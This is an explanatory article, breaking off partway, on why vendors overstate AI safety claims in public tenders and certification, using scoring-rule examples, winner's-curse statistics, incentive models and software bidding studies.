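# Overpromising in competitive procurement and certification of AI safety claims

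## How AI systems are bought and certified

Procurement is how an organisation obtains goods and services from outside suppliers. Most public bodies that use artificial intelligence get it this way. Five of the seven US cities studied in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), by Johnson, Silva and colleagues, could not develop AI themselves and depended on vendors, the companies that sell AI products or services.

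Vendors make capability claims about what their systems can do and how well, and safety claims about how rarely or mildly those systems will fail or cause harm. A vendor overpromises when it commits to more than it can deliver, whether from error, optimism or intent. Vendors overpromised long before AI, but safety claims about AI systems are especially hard for buyers to check because they usually concern uncommon failures on questions nobody has asked yet.

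Buyers who cannot check vendors' claims themselves rely on tenders and certification. A tender is a formal competition in which vendors submit offers and the buyer picks one by published rules. Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product or organisation meets a specified standard.

### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefits. It starts by writing a statement of need that covers what the chatbot must do, for whom, and what could go wrong. For US federal agencies, the rules for this step are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies must bring together staff from different specialities to list the likely risks. They must also judge early on whether the use is "high-impact", which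 roughly means that decisions affecting people's rights, safety or access to services will be based mainly on the system's output.

Next the buyer announces the tender, often as a request for proposals (RFP), a document that sets out the need and invites written offers. Article 67 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive requires the buyer to publish the relative weight of each award criterion, or at least their order of importance. Similarly, under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, the buyer can award the contract only to the offer that meets its requirements and does best under the published method, according to Welsh Government guidance. Publication protects vendors from favouritism, but it also lets every vendor see which promises count most before writing an offer.

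The buyer's staff score the vendors' written responses. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to compare scores and choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A demonstration is some help, but a vendor can rehearse it. OMB requires federal agencies to test proposed systems before the award "to the greatest extent practicable". The cities in the interviews, however, had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, so they were in effect scoring a description of it.

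After the award, the buyer and vendor settle a contract, which binds the vendor only to the promises from its offer that the contract includes. At acceptance, the buyer checks the delivered system against what it ordered. This is often the first chance to discover an overstatement. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) describes a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning supplier after the first delivery because the product, apparently not an AI system, lacked a promised feature. A failure that affects one answer in twenty can be harder to detect than a missing feature because it may not appear on first use.

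The last stage is monitoring. OMB requires federal contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the agency must use its own data for any independent evaluation. The vendor should have no access to that data, which should resemble the data the system handles in real use. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version and to restore the old one if the new one falls short. Practice may differ from these written rules, many of which are qualified by the phrase "if practicable."

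### Routes that skip the competition

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without going through these stages. Purchasing rules typically exempt small sums, so an employee with a government purchasing card can subscribe to a cheap AI tool without asking anyone. The exemption is based on the idea that expensive projects are the risky ones. That is reasonably accurate for construction, but a free transcription service that records confidential meetings is also risky. A city may also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government negotiated, usually without reopening the terms.

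Donated systems can also escape the usual procurement checks. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts how the data company Palantir donated predictive policing software to the New Orleans police department. Because no money changed hands, the donation did not trigger those checks, and council members did not know about the arrangement. The public learned of it in 2018.

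In a fourth route, the vendor adds AI features to software the buyer already has under contract, without the buyer having to decide anything. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before this happens. But its memorandum exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, provided the product has substantial uses apart from AI. A draft contract clause the US General Services Administration (GSA) revised in June 2026 contains a similar exemption for language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

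GSA, which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole federal government, has made some of the best-known AI systems nearly free. In late November 2026, the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", its current term for AI) offered Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027, Anthropic's Claude at a 40% discount on usage, and OpenAI's ChatGPT at a 50% discount on usage. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under such deals, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. GSA advises agencies to run a pilot with a small group of users before any large purchase, but a price of 47 cents gives them little reason to compare products first. In the FedScoop report, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman warns that the real drawbacks, including dependence on the tool and a weaker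 negotiating position, come later.

Rules that apply only to tenders will miss a large share of AI purchases. Still, the pressure to overpromise is easiest to see in tenders, because the buyer publishes how much a promise counts toward a bid's score.

### How a promise becomes points

A scoring rule is the formula that turns price and promised quality into the points that decide a tender. Take an invented one for the housing chatbot, with 100 points in all. Price earns up to 40 points: 40 times the lowest price offered, divided by the vendor's own price. Capability earns up to 40, and the two vendors tie on it at 30 each. Safety earns up to 20, according to the share of test questions that the vendor says its chatbot answers safely:

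safety points = 20 × (claimed safe-response rate − 90) / 10

A claim of 90% therefore earns no points, and a claim of 100% earns all 20. Vendor A bids $1.0 million and claims 99%, while Vendor B bids $0.9 million and claims 96%.

| | Price points | Capability points | Safety points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, claiming 99% | 36 | 30 | 18 | 84 |
| Vendor B, claiming 96% | 40 | 30 | 12 | 82 |
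| Vendor A at a true rate of 95% | 36 | 30 | 10 | 76 |

Vendor A wins by two points. Suppose B's figure is accurate but A's true rate is 95%. An honest offer from A would have scored 76, and B would have won. Instead, the city pays $100,000 more for a chatbot that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, compared with 4% for B's.

If A had honestly claimed 95%, it would have had to cut its price by more than $145,000 to win, because both vendors score 80 when A charges $855,000. Overstating its safety by four percentage points let A avoid that cut and cost it nothing.

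Georgia DOAS's *RFP Cost Scoring*, part of the US state's purchasing manual, calls the price part of the formula "a common scoring method". In its example, a supplier asking $55,000 against a rival's $50,000 receives 272.7 of the 300 points for cost. A 40% weight for price is not unusual either. In the 382 tenders that Stilger and colleagues analysed, all from 2011 and 2012 and mostly for things other than IT, the weight of price ranged from 20% to 95%, with a median of 50%. The safety part of the formula is invented, and a real buyer might well have evaluators award those points by judgement. That would make the calculation less exact but would not remove the incentive to overpromise.

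Because the formula measures each price against the lowest one, an offer with no chance of winning can change the result. If a third vendor enters the chatbot tender with a poor product at $0.5 million, A's price points fall to 20 and B's to 22.2. B's advantage on price shrinks from 4 points to 2.2, while A's advantage on claimed safety stays at 6. The safety claim A needs to win therefore drops from more than 98% to more than about 97.1%. A similar effect occurred in the Dutch municipality's tender. When the municipality removed its failed winner and applied the formula again to the two remaining suppliers, the one that had come third beat the one that had come second, and the matter went to court. The law firm SHMA quotes British government guidance that relative price scoring "should be treated with caution".

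The choice of formula can change who wins. When Stilger and colleagues ran 27 formulas on their tenders, two formulas picked the same winner in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. The weights may also soon change in Europe, where a September 2026 proposal would normally give quality at least 30% of the award weighting, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Parliament and Council have yet to consider the proposal. There are good reasons to stop buying on price alone, but much of what counts as quality is a statement about the future, which is harder to hold a vendor to than a price.

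### Where an overstatement comes from

Vendor A's four extra points could have come about in several ways, and the score sheet would look the same in each.

A may have made an honest mistake. Perhaps it tested the chatbot on its own questions and accurately reported its 99% score, but the city's residents wrote differently. Emily Royall, who led technology pilots for the city of San Antonio, writes in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that classification algorithms trained on closed campuses in distant midwestern cities often failed when used in San Antonio. Johnson and colleagues note that public-sector uses lack standard test sets, so vendors report figures from their own data and buyers cannot easily compare them. A buyer who picks the best-looking offer also tends to pick the one that, by mistake, overstates its performance the most, an effect known as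 the winner's curse.

Vendor A may instead have been optimistic. It measured 95%, but delivery is six months away, its engineers have a fix in mind, and 99% looks reachable, so it puts 99% in the offer. That figure is a forecast presented as a measurement. Unlike a vendor that makes an honest error, an optimistic vendor has seen the lower figure and discounted it.

A vendor that measured 95%, expected 95%, and wrote 99% because 95% would lose the bid has deliberately misstated its system's performance. A buyer who finds the shortfall at acceptance usually cannot tell whether the vendor lied or made an honest mistake, yet the remedy depends on which it was. Better test questions would correct an honest mistake but would not stop a vendor from lying. A penalty deters lying, but it helps with honest mistakes only if it frightens the vendor into checking its claims.

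Some claims are too vague to be false. "Industry-leading safeguards" commits the vendor to nothing, but an evaluator scoring bids on a scale from 1 to 15 can still give it points. Claims with numbers can be just as vague. "99% safe" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which questions were asked, what counts as a safe answer, and who judges. The law addresses this mainly through duties on buyers. British award criteria must be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and the EU directive requires buyers to write specifications that let them verify vendors' claims, and to check those claims when in doubt. However, a city may not have anyone able to do the checking.

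### What a certificate covers

Several of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted someone else to vet AI systems for them, for instance through a certification programme. Vendors already display certificates, but most of these concern the vendor's organisation, while buyers want to know about the product.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Danny Manimbo and Joe Sigman describe the audit in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026). They work for Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, so their account is a good guide to the procedure but less neutral about its value. The organisation first decides whether it is a user, provider or developer of AI and which systems it wants the certificate to cover. It assesses how those systems could affect people, identifies the risks, records them in a register and decides how to treat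 them. It then selects the applicable controls from the standard's list and justifies the selection in writing. The auditor checks whether the organisation has these processes in place and follows them.

ISO/IEC 27001 follows much the same steps for information security, covering matters such as who can access the data and how the organisation handles a breach. SOC 2, common among American software companies, is strictly speaking an accountant's report. The accountant examines a company's controls over security, and optionally over matters such as confidentiality and privacy, against criteria from the US accountants' professional body.

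If vendor A held all three, its customer data might be very well protected, which matters to a city holding benefit records but doesn't affect whether the chatbot gives a tenant dangerous advice. Its AI management might also be exemplary. A could measure its safe-response rate at 95%, enter unsafe answers in the risk register, assign someone to watch them, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and pass its ISO/IEC 42001 audit without hiding anything, because the standard sets no maximum failure rate. If the city gave points for the certificate, A and an equally well-run B would get the same number, and the scores would still not show the difference between A's 95% and B's 99%.

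The certificate's scope lists particular systems, and the one on offer may not be among them. Many vendors also build on another developer's model, in which case the vendor and the developer may share responsibility for some of the controls, as Manimbo and Sigman explain.

Process certificates can still be useful. A vendor that keeps a risk register probably knows its own failure rate better than one that does not, which should reduce honest error at least. The size of that effect has to be measured, and certification schemes have failures of their own.

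To support the 99% claim, somebody has to test this version of the chatbot on these questions, with this definition of a safe answer. A third-party audit, an examination by someone who is neither vendor nor buyer, can include such a test, but not every audit does. Royall wrote in September 2025 that cities can rely on clear performance standards and independent accredited laboratories for goods such as water treatment chemicals, but that no equivalent yet existed for AI. Newer schemes have begun to fill this gap. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), combines governance requirements with technical testing, according to Manimbo and Sigman. A buyer shown such a certificate would still want to see the test results and know whether the vendor has changed the model since.

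## Why choosing the best offer favours overstated promises

A buyer who picks the highest figure in a tender will, on average, get less than that figure, even if every vendor reports exactly what it found. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it is worse when vendors lie.

### Selection among honest vendors

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described the winner's curse in 1971, according to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988). It can arise when several companies bid for drilling rights to the same piece of land, which are worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of that value are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The winner tends to be a company with one of the highest estimates. It may then lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected, and Thaler counts both as versions of the curse. The engineers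 remarked that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who beats fifty should feel "ill".

The effect can be strong enough to overcome a general tendency to guess low. Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

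Thaler notes that the curse cannot occur if every bidder is rational. A rational oil company would estimate what the land is worth assuming that all its rivals valued it less, and would lower its bid. It has good reason to learn to do this, because it loses its own money when it overbids. But if a chatbot's safe-response rate turns out lower than its vendor claimed, tenants get bad advice and the city deals with the consequences, while the vendor may still get paid. The vendor therefore has much less reason to correct errors in its own favour.

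For software projects, there is a formula for the size of the effect. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, looks at vendors who estimate how much work a project will take. He assumes that their estimates are right on average and that estimated and actual effort both follow normal distributions. The expected overrun of the chosen vendor is then:

expected overrun = (1 − ρ × σ_actual / σ_estimated) × (1 − w)

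Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, σ_actual and σ_estimated are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort, and w is the chosen vendor's estimate divided by the average of all the estimates. The ratio w equals 1 if the buyer picks an average offer and falls as the buyer chooses lower estimates.

In Jørgensen's example, the correlation between estimated and actual effort is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort (a ratio of 0.5), and the buyer picks an offer at half the average estimate (w = 0.5). The expected overrun is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5), or 35% of the average estimate. If the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the winner's is 500, only 30% of the winner's 500-hour advantage is real, so the job should take about 850 hours. A buyer would probably compare the extra 350 hours with the 500 the winner promised, which makes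 the overrun 70%.

The same logic applies to safety claims, except that the buyer picks the highest figure instead of the lowest. Suppose five vendors compete to supply the housing chatbot. True safe-response rates among vendors of this kind average 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each vendor measures its rate honestly, but with an error that has a standard deviation of 4 points, perhaps because its test questions differ from the ones residents ask. If the errors are independent of the true rates, the claimed rates have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

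The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The highest claim therefore averages 90 + 1.163 × 5, or about 95.8%. (This ignores the fact that no rate can exceed 100%.)

To estimate the truth behind that claim, the buyer has to shrink it towards the average. Real differences between vendors account for 3² / 5² = 0.36 of the variance in the claims, so on average only 36% of a vendor's apparent lead is real:

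expected true rate = 90 + 0.36 × (95.8 − 90) ≈ 92.1%

The winner's claim overstates its safety by 3.7 percentage points, even though no one lied. The city expects about 4 unsafe answers in every 100 and gets about 8. Still, the winner's actual rate of safe answers, 92.1%, is better than the 90% the city would get by choosing at random. The city is right to prefer the highest claim, and its only mistake is expecting the winner to be as safe as claimed.

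Adding more vendors improves the winner a little and increases the overstatement by more:

| Vendors competing | Highest claim, on average | True rate behind it | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 92.8% | 91.0% | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 97.7% | 92.8% | 4.9 points |

A vendor who understood this would bid more cautiously as the number of rivals grew. But Jørgensen reports in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* that the bidding managers he interviewed at software companies commonly bid as usual or more aggressively when they faced many rivals, because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

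A minimum requirement does not solve the problem either. If the city considers only vendors that claim at least 95%, their average claim is 97.6% but their average true figure is 92.7%. Most of these vendors do not meet the requirement.

In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) estimated how much disappointment comes from selection and how much from biased estimates. They used 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure, each with between 1 and 33 options. The total cost overrun was $2.77 billion, and they attribute only about 24% of it to systematic bias, whether from optimism or strategy, and the rest to selection. This split depends on a statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected options would have cost. If it is roughly right, penalties and training that made the estimates less optimistic would have left most of the overrun in place.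 The share could easily be different for AI, where safety claims may be easier for vendors to distort than construction estimates.

### When a vendor inflates its claim on purpose

A vendor that knows its true rate can choose how much to add to it. Suppose it adds x percentage points. A simple model of its expected profit is:

expected profit = (p + b × x) × (M − q × F × x)

The first bracket is the vendor's chance of winning, where p is its chance with an honest claim and b is how much each point of overstatement adds. The second is its expected profit if it wins, where M is the profit from the contract, q is the probability that the buyer detects the overstatement, and F is the penalty per point.

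A small inflation brings in b × M per point through a better chance of winning. It costs p × q × F per point, because the vendor risks the penalty only when it wins. The vendor therefore inflates its claim when b × M > p × q × F, and the most profitable amount is:

x = M / (2 × q × F) − p / (2 × b)

Suppose a vendor has a 20% chance of winning with an honest bid (p = 0.2), and each point of overstatement raises that chance by three percentage points (b = 0.03). The contract is worth $1 million in profit, and the penalty is $500,000 per point. If the buyer detects overstatements 10% of the time, the vendor maximises its expected profit by overstating by 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 points. This doubles its chance of winning to 40% and raises its expected profit from $200,000 to about $267,000. If caught, the vendor would owe $3.3 million, more than three times the profit from the contract, but overstating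 is still profitable on average because the buyer misses it 90% of the time.

At a detection probability of 0.2, the best inflation falls to 1.7 points. At 0.3, it is zero, because an extra point would bring in $30,000 and cost the same amount. Moderately good checking is enough to keep this vendor honest. The numbers are invented, though, and the model assumes that a large overstatement is no easier to spot than a small one, which is probably too pessimistic.

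Weaker vendors have more reason to exaggerate. A vendor with a 10% chance of winning honestly would still exaggerate by 1.7 points when the chance of detection is 30%, because it would probably have lost the contract anyway and so has less to lose if caught. Checks that deter the favourite may therefore not deter weaker vendors.

Penalties also stop deterring further exaggeration once they exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the vendor would close down if it owed more than $1 million. It reaches that limit after inflating its claim by two points, and inflating it further adds nothing to the penalty it would pay. Even with a 30% chance of detection, adding eight points would raise its expected profit from $200,000 to $308,000.

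The model treats rivals' claims as given, but rivals may be inflating theirs too. If all five vendors in the earlier example added the same amount, the same one would win, and any vendor that stopped alone would be less likely to win. In practice, some will exaggerate more than others, and the buyer will tend to pick one that exaggerates a lot. If the vendors add 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, independently of their true quality and measurement error, the highest claim would average 99.8% without a cap at 100%, and the winner's true figure would average 91.8%. The winner would be only slightly worse than before, but the average overstatement would grow from 3.7 points to 8. With the cap, two or more vendors would claim 100% in about one such tender in ten, and the buyer could not tell from their claims which of them was better.

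### Promised quality that nobody can enforce

Economists who study promises that cost the vendor nothing usually start from Yeon-Koo Che's 1993 model of scoring auctions, in which vendors offer a price and a level of quality and the winner has to deliver both. Each vendor raises its promised quality only until a further improvement would cost more than it is worth in points. Under those conditions the best scoring auction does better for the buyer than an auction on price alone.

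Without enforcement, the result changes completely. *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2025) analyses quality that the buyer can see after delivery but could not prove in court. The winning vendor gets the same price whatever it delivers, and quality costs money, so in a one-off contract it delivers none of the unenforceable quality. Vendors know this before they bid, so if the buyer gave points for promised quality, each vendor would promise the maximum and none would gain an advantage.

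In the housing chatbot example, every vendor therefore claims 100% and collects all 20 safety points. Capability is also tied, so the cheapest offer wins, even though the city thinks it has given safety a weight of 20%.

The cheapest vendor may be cheap because it skipped safety testing. If Vendor B spends $100,000 on testing and Vendor A spends nothing, A can undercut B by almost that amount and still make more profit. This is adverse selection, which *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) describes as arising when the lowest-cost bidders are also the low-quality suppliers. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) gives custom software as an example of a purchase whose quality may remain uncertain until long after the contract is signed.

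In Zhang's model, a single number stands for both a vendor's quality and its cost, so a worse vendor has lower costs and can always afford to bid less than a better one. Zhang finds that the best auction for the buyer may have to ban bids in the price ranges where a lower price is most likely to mean worse quality. Lopomo and colleagues' version has a price floor, with a lottery if several vendors bid at it. In both cases, the buyer gives up some price competition to reduce the risk of getting a bad product. But the buyer can set the right limits only if it knows roughly how quality varies across vendors, and a city buying its first chatbot probably doesn't.

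A vendor can also win by being unusually willing to break its promise. Spulber's *Auctions and Contract Enforcement* (1990) is an early treatment of this problem. *Procurement Under Default Risk* (2009) cites it for the point that competitive bidding encourages a low, winning bid from the bidder most likely to default. In the later paper's own model, vendors discover what a job costs only after winning it, and they differ in how much they would lose by walking away.

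To see how this works, suppose a job will cost either $600,000 or $1.2 million, with equal probability. A vendor that always finishes its work needs $900,000 to break even. A second vendor has little reputation to protect and would lose only $50,000 by defaulting, so it will finish the job only if it turns out to be cheap. It can break even at $650,000:

0.5 × ($650,000 − $600,000) − 0.5 × $50,000 = 0

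The second vendor can bid $250,000 less than the first only because it plans to leave the buyer with the bad outcomes, not because it is more efficient. An AI vendor might do something similar without formally defaulting. It could promise a safety fix, then quietly deliver the system without it if the fix proves expensive.

Spulber also found that when the penalty for default is low enough, all bidders make the same bid, so the auction cannot identify the most efficient bidder.

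Some disappointing contracts have a more favourable explanation. *Optimal Cost Overruns* (Herweg and Schwarz, 2017) argues that a buyer may sensibly auction a basic design, knowing that it will probably renegotiate and pay for a better one later. Vendors' costs differ less for the basic design, so they compete harder on it. The final price often exceeds the original one, but in the paper's main model the most efficient vendor still wins and the buyer gets the best design for its money. The paper also finds that a scoring auction loses its usual advantage over a price-only auction if the buyer cannot rule out renegotiation.

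An overrun therefore does not prove that the buyer chose badly or that the vendor lied. This argument applies less well to safety claims, because Herweg and Schwarz assume that both sides know the contract may change and then agree on the change. A city whose chatbot gives more unsafe answers than promised may not know that there is anything to renegotiate.

### Why weak certificates attract weak vendors

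A certificate should help because it replaces the vendor's word with someone else's judgement. How much it helps depends on which vendors apply, which in turn depends on how hard the certificate is to get.

In a hypothetical market of 50 strong vendors and 50 weak ones, applying for a certificate costs $30,000, and holding it brings in $100,000 of extra profit. Under a strict test, strong vendors pass 95% of the time and weak vendors 10% of the time. A weak vendor would spend $30,000 for an expected return of $10,000, so weak vendors do not apply and every certified vendor is strong.

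Now suppose the certifier relaxes the test so that all the strong vendors and 80% of the weak ones would pass. It then makes sense for every vendor to apply, and 50 strong vendors and 40 weak ones get the certificate. The certificate becomes almost useless, because only 56% of the certified vendors are strong, compared with 50% of the whole market.

The pass rate would not reveal the difference. It is 95% under the strict test, because weak vendors stay away, and 90% under the lax one.

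Worse, strong vendors often have other ways to show their quality, such as pointing to satisfied customers. Suppose 30 of them decide that the lax certificate is no longer worth the money. That leaves 20 strong and 40 weak vendors with the certificate, and 30 strong and 10 weak vendors without it, so a buyer would do better to pick an uncertified vendor.

A published scoring rule can keep weak vendors paying for a certificate that evaluators privately disregard, because the certificate remains worth having as long as tenders give it a fixed number of points. Without such a rule, buyers would probably stop caring about the certificate, and weak vendors would then stop paying for it.

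Certifiers can have a financial reason to relax their tests, because the applicant commonly both chooses the certifier and pays it. Suppose an annual audit brings in $20,000 and a client normally stays for five years, making it worth $100,000. If failing the client creates a 50% chance that it will move to a rival, the expected loss is $50,000. If the certifier passes an undeserving client, there might be a 2% chance that someone later traces a serious failure back to the certificate, costing the certifier $1 million in lost business. The expected loss is then $20,000, so leniency is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%.

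This incentive can influence even honest auditors. Many standards require judgement, and auditors find it easier to resolve a borderline case in favour of a client they want to keep. The temptation is stronger with safety claims because the failures they concern are often rare and hard to trace to a bad audit.

Vendors can exploit even honest certifiers. If each certifier mistakenly passes a weak product 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a vendor that submits a weak product to three of them has a 49% chance of getting at least one certificate. The buyer sees the pass but not the failures. This is much the same problem as choosing the highest of several noisy claims, except that the vendor chooses instead of the buyer.

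Certifiers have a reason to be strict, since a scandal could make all their certificates worthless. That reason is stronger for a certifier with many clients, if bad audits come to light. Another safeguard is to stop applicants from choosing and paying their own auditors, as researchers did in a field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Where the argument fails

This argument applies only weakly to qualities that a buyer can measure easily. Albano and colleagues contrast the speed of a photocopier, which a contract can specify, with the user-friendliness of software, which it cannot. A safe-response rate is somewhere in between, because it becomes measurable once the buyer has fixed the questions and defined a safe answer.

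Better measurement corrects the buyer's expectations and also leads to a safer choice. If the city tested all five chatbots itself and reduced the standard deviation of the error from 4 points to 1, the highest score would average 93.7% and the winner's true score 93.3%, an overstatement of only 0.4 points. The winner would also be 1.2 points safer on average than before, because the city would more often pick a vendor that really was good.

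The prospect of repeat business can protect quality that no contract can enforce. *Reputation and Mechanism Choice in Procurement Auctions* (Brosig-Koch and Heinrich, 2012) summarises a few models of this, including the one in *A model of selective tendering* (Kim, 1998). In these models, the buyer threatens to exclude a vendor from future auctions if it delivers poor quality. The threat works if the vendor would lose more in future trade than it gains by delivering poor quality.

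Suppose a vendor can save $200,000 by skipping its safety work, but would then lose later contracts worth $50,000 a year in expected profit. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, starting with next year's, those contracts are worth $450,000 today, and it will do the safety work. At 70%, they are worth about $117,000, and it will skip the work. The percentage reflects both impatience and doubt that there will be future contracts, so the threat of losing them has less effect on a start-up that may not exist in two years than on an established company. A past-performance score is a milder version of this threat.

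In *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009) find that the more important the unenforceable part of quality is, the fewer vendors the buyer should invite to compete, so that each has more future business to lose. If that part is crucial, it can be best to deal with a single vendor and keep renewing the contract while performance stays good. They cite Toyota as a company that relies on a small, stable group of trusted suppliers. But a small group can collude on price more easily, and a public buyer may have to keep its tenders open to everyone.

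Large penalties can also work, as the inflation example showed, if they are credible. According to *Procurement Under Default Risk*, they are a poor fit when performance is hard to measure, when the vendor is a small firm with little to lose, or when going to court costs too much relative to the contract. A small city buying a chatbot from a start-up could face all three problems. A large company that sells the same system to hundreds of public bodies has much more to lose, at least if those bodies talk to each other.

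Finally, buyers can discount vendors' claims. If all the claims are equally noisy, shrinking them towards the average gives the city a realistic forecast but does not change who wins. Shrinkage can change the winner when some claims rest on better evidence than others. Suppose one vendor claims 96% with an error of 4 points, and another claims 94% with an error of 1 point. Shrinkage turns the first claim into 92.2% and the second into 93.6%, so the city should choose the second vendor.

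This works well for honest error, as long as the buyer knows roughly how large the errors are, but less well for deliberate inflation. If the city assumes that everyone exaggerates by three points and subtracts three from every claim, a vendor that honestly reports 95% gets credit for 92%. The easiest way for it to get credit for 95% is to claim 98%.

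## Evidence from bidding experiments and contract records

Contract records rarely show what the losing vendors would have delivered, so it is hard to tell the winner's curse from ordinary bad luck. One solution is to have every bidder do the job.

### When everyone does the work

Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development*, asked software professionals to estimate how much effort a set of programming tasks would take, and then to complete them. Twenty developers all did the same five tasks, according to his slides *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*. He could therefore compare every estimate with the actual effort, including the high estimates that a client looking for a bargain would have rejected.

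The lower the estimate, the higher the risk of an overrun. Jørgensen concluded that selection could explain much of the overrun in software projects, even without a general tendency to underestimate. He also reported that the overrun formula was quite accurate on a real dataset.

The slides also report that in-house software projects, where no client picks among vendors, have no effort overrun on average. Software projects in general overrun their budgets by about 30%, according to Jørgensen's *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*. Selection among vendors probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since in-house teams also know the software better and don't have to win the work.

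Jørgensen also gave software providers a scenario involving selection bias, and they showed little awareness of it, so even experienced vendors may not correct for the winner's curse.

Software estimates for the same job can also vary widely, which makes the winner's curse stronger. In the bidding-format study, 30 outsourcing companies bid on a real project, a web-based tool with a 27-page specification. Their bids for the full version ranged from $2,000 to $37,000, and the lowest bid with an acceptable proposal was $2,800. None of the companies mentioned ready-made components that could explain a very low price.

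The order in which companies priced two versions of the work also seemed to affect their bids. Companies that priced the full version before a reduced one bid $12,589 on average for the full version, while those that priced the reduced version first bid $15,482. That difference could easily be due to chance, but an earlier experiment had found a larger one in the same direction. Jørgensen warns clients not to ask for the full version first just to get lower bids, because those bids are likely to be over-optimistic.

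### Cheap bids on a software marketplace

A client with a fixed-price contract may not care how many hours the vendor works. But a vendor that has bid too low may cut corners to avoid a loss. Jørgensen looked for signs of this in the records of vWorker, a website where clients posted software jobs and freelancers and small companies bid for them.

The records cover 785,326 projects between 2001 and 2012. Jørgensen left out jobs worth less than $100 and jobs with only one bidder, because in those the client had no choice between vendors. That left 111,487 projects. He counted a project as a failure if the client rated the vendor's work 3 or lower out of 10, or if the project was cancelled after arbitration. By that measure, 28% failed.

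Among vendors with similar records on earlier jobs, choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with 9% higher odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success). Jørgensen calls this an increase in likelihood, but a 9% increase in odds would raise a 28% chance of failure to just under 30%. The effect is small, although nearly a third of clients chose a bid at least that far below the average.

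The vendor's history made more difference. A new project's odds of failure were 33% higher if 15% of the vendor's earlier projects had failed rather than 5%, which would raise a 28% chance of failure to 34%.

Clients who cared most about price tended to choose vendors with worse track records. To see how much this mattered, Jørgensen compared project failure rates. The rate was 22% when vendors had track records similar to those of the vendors typically chosen by the least price-focused clients, and 30% when the records were similar to those of vendors chosen by the most price-focused clients.

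The correlation between a vendor's price and its past performance was zero, so price-focused clients apparently got weaker vendors because they gave less weight to skill. Models that assume low-cost vendors are also low-quality therefore don't describe this marketplace well. Price was, however, a weak sign that the job might go badly.

Clients who favor low prices may also be bad at managing software projects, which would produce the same pattern. Jørgensen checked this by adding each client's history of failed projects to the analysis. The client's history helped predict failure, but including it hardly changed the effects of price and vendor history.

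The main limitation is that the jobs were small. Across the whole site, the median price was $50 and the highest was $30,000. The pattern held when Jørgensen looked only at the largest 10% of projects, but most of those were still far smaller than a typical public contract. The site also published vendors' ratings and let clients refuse to pay for work that was too poor to accept, protections that a city may lack.

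The measure of failure is also a poor guide to safety. Clients gave 72% of projects the top score of 10, but they could only mark a vendor down for problems they noticed, so a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to one tenant in twenty might well have scored 10.

The marketplace records provide some evidence that repeat business protects quality. When a job attracted only one bid, the client had worked with that vendor before in 76% of cases, and 7% of the projects failed. When a job attracted more than one bid, the client and vendor had worked together before in 11% of cases, and 28% of the projects failed. But clients rehire vendors who did well, so some of this difference would exist even if the prospect of future work didn't change anyone's behaviour.

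### Higher promises at lower prices in Italy

The vWorker data include outcomes but not how much quality each vendor promised. The best records of promises here come from Italy, where Albano, Dini and Zampino studied 20 government IT contracts worth €428.7 million in total for *Suppliers' Behavior in Competitive Tendering* (2008). All three worked for Consip, the public procurement agency that had awarded the contracts on behalf of the Ministry of Economy and Finance. The contracts were mostly for developing and maintaining software and websites, and the bidders included IBM, Accenture and Siemens.

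Vendors submitted 136 bids. The authors dropped four that were incomplete or abnormally low, so their results rest on 132.

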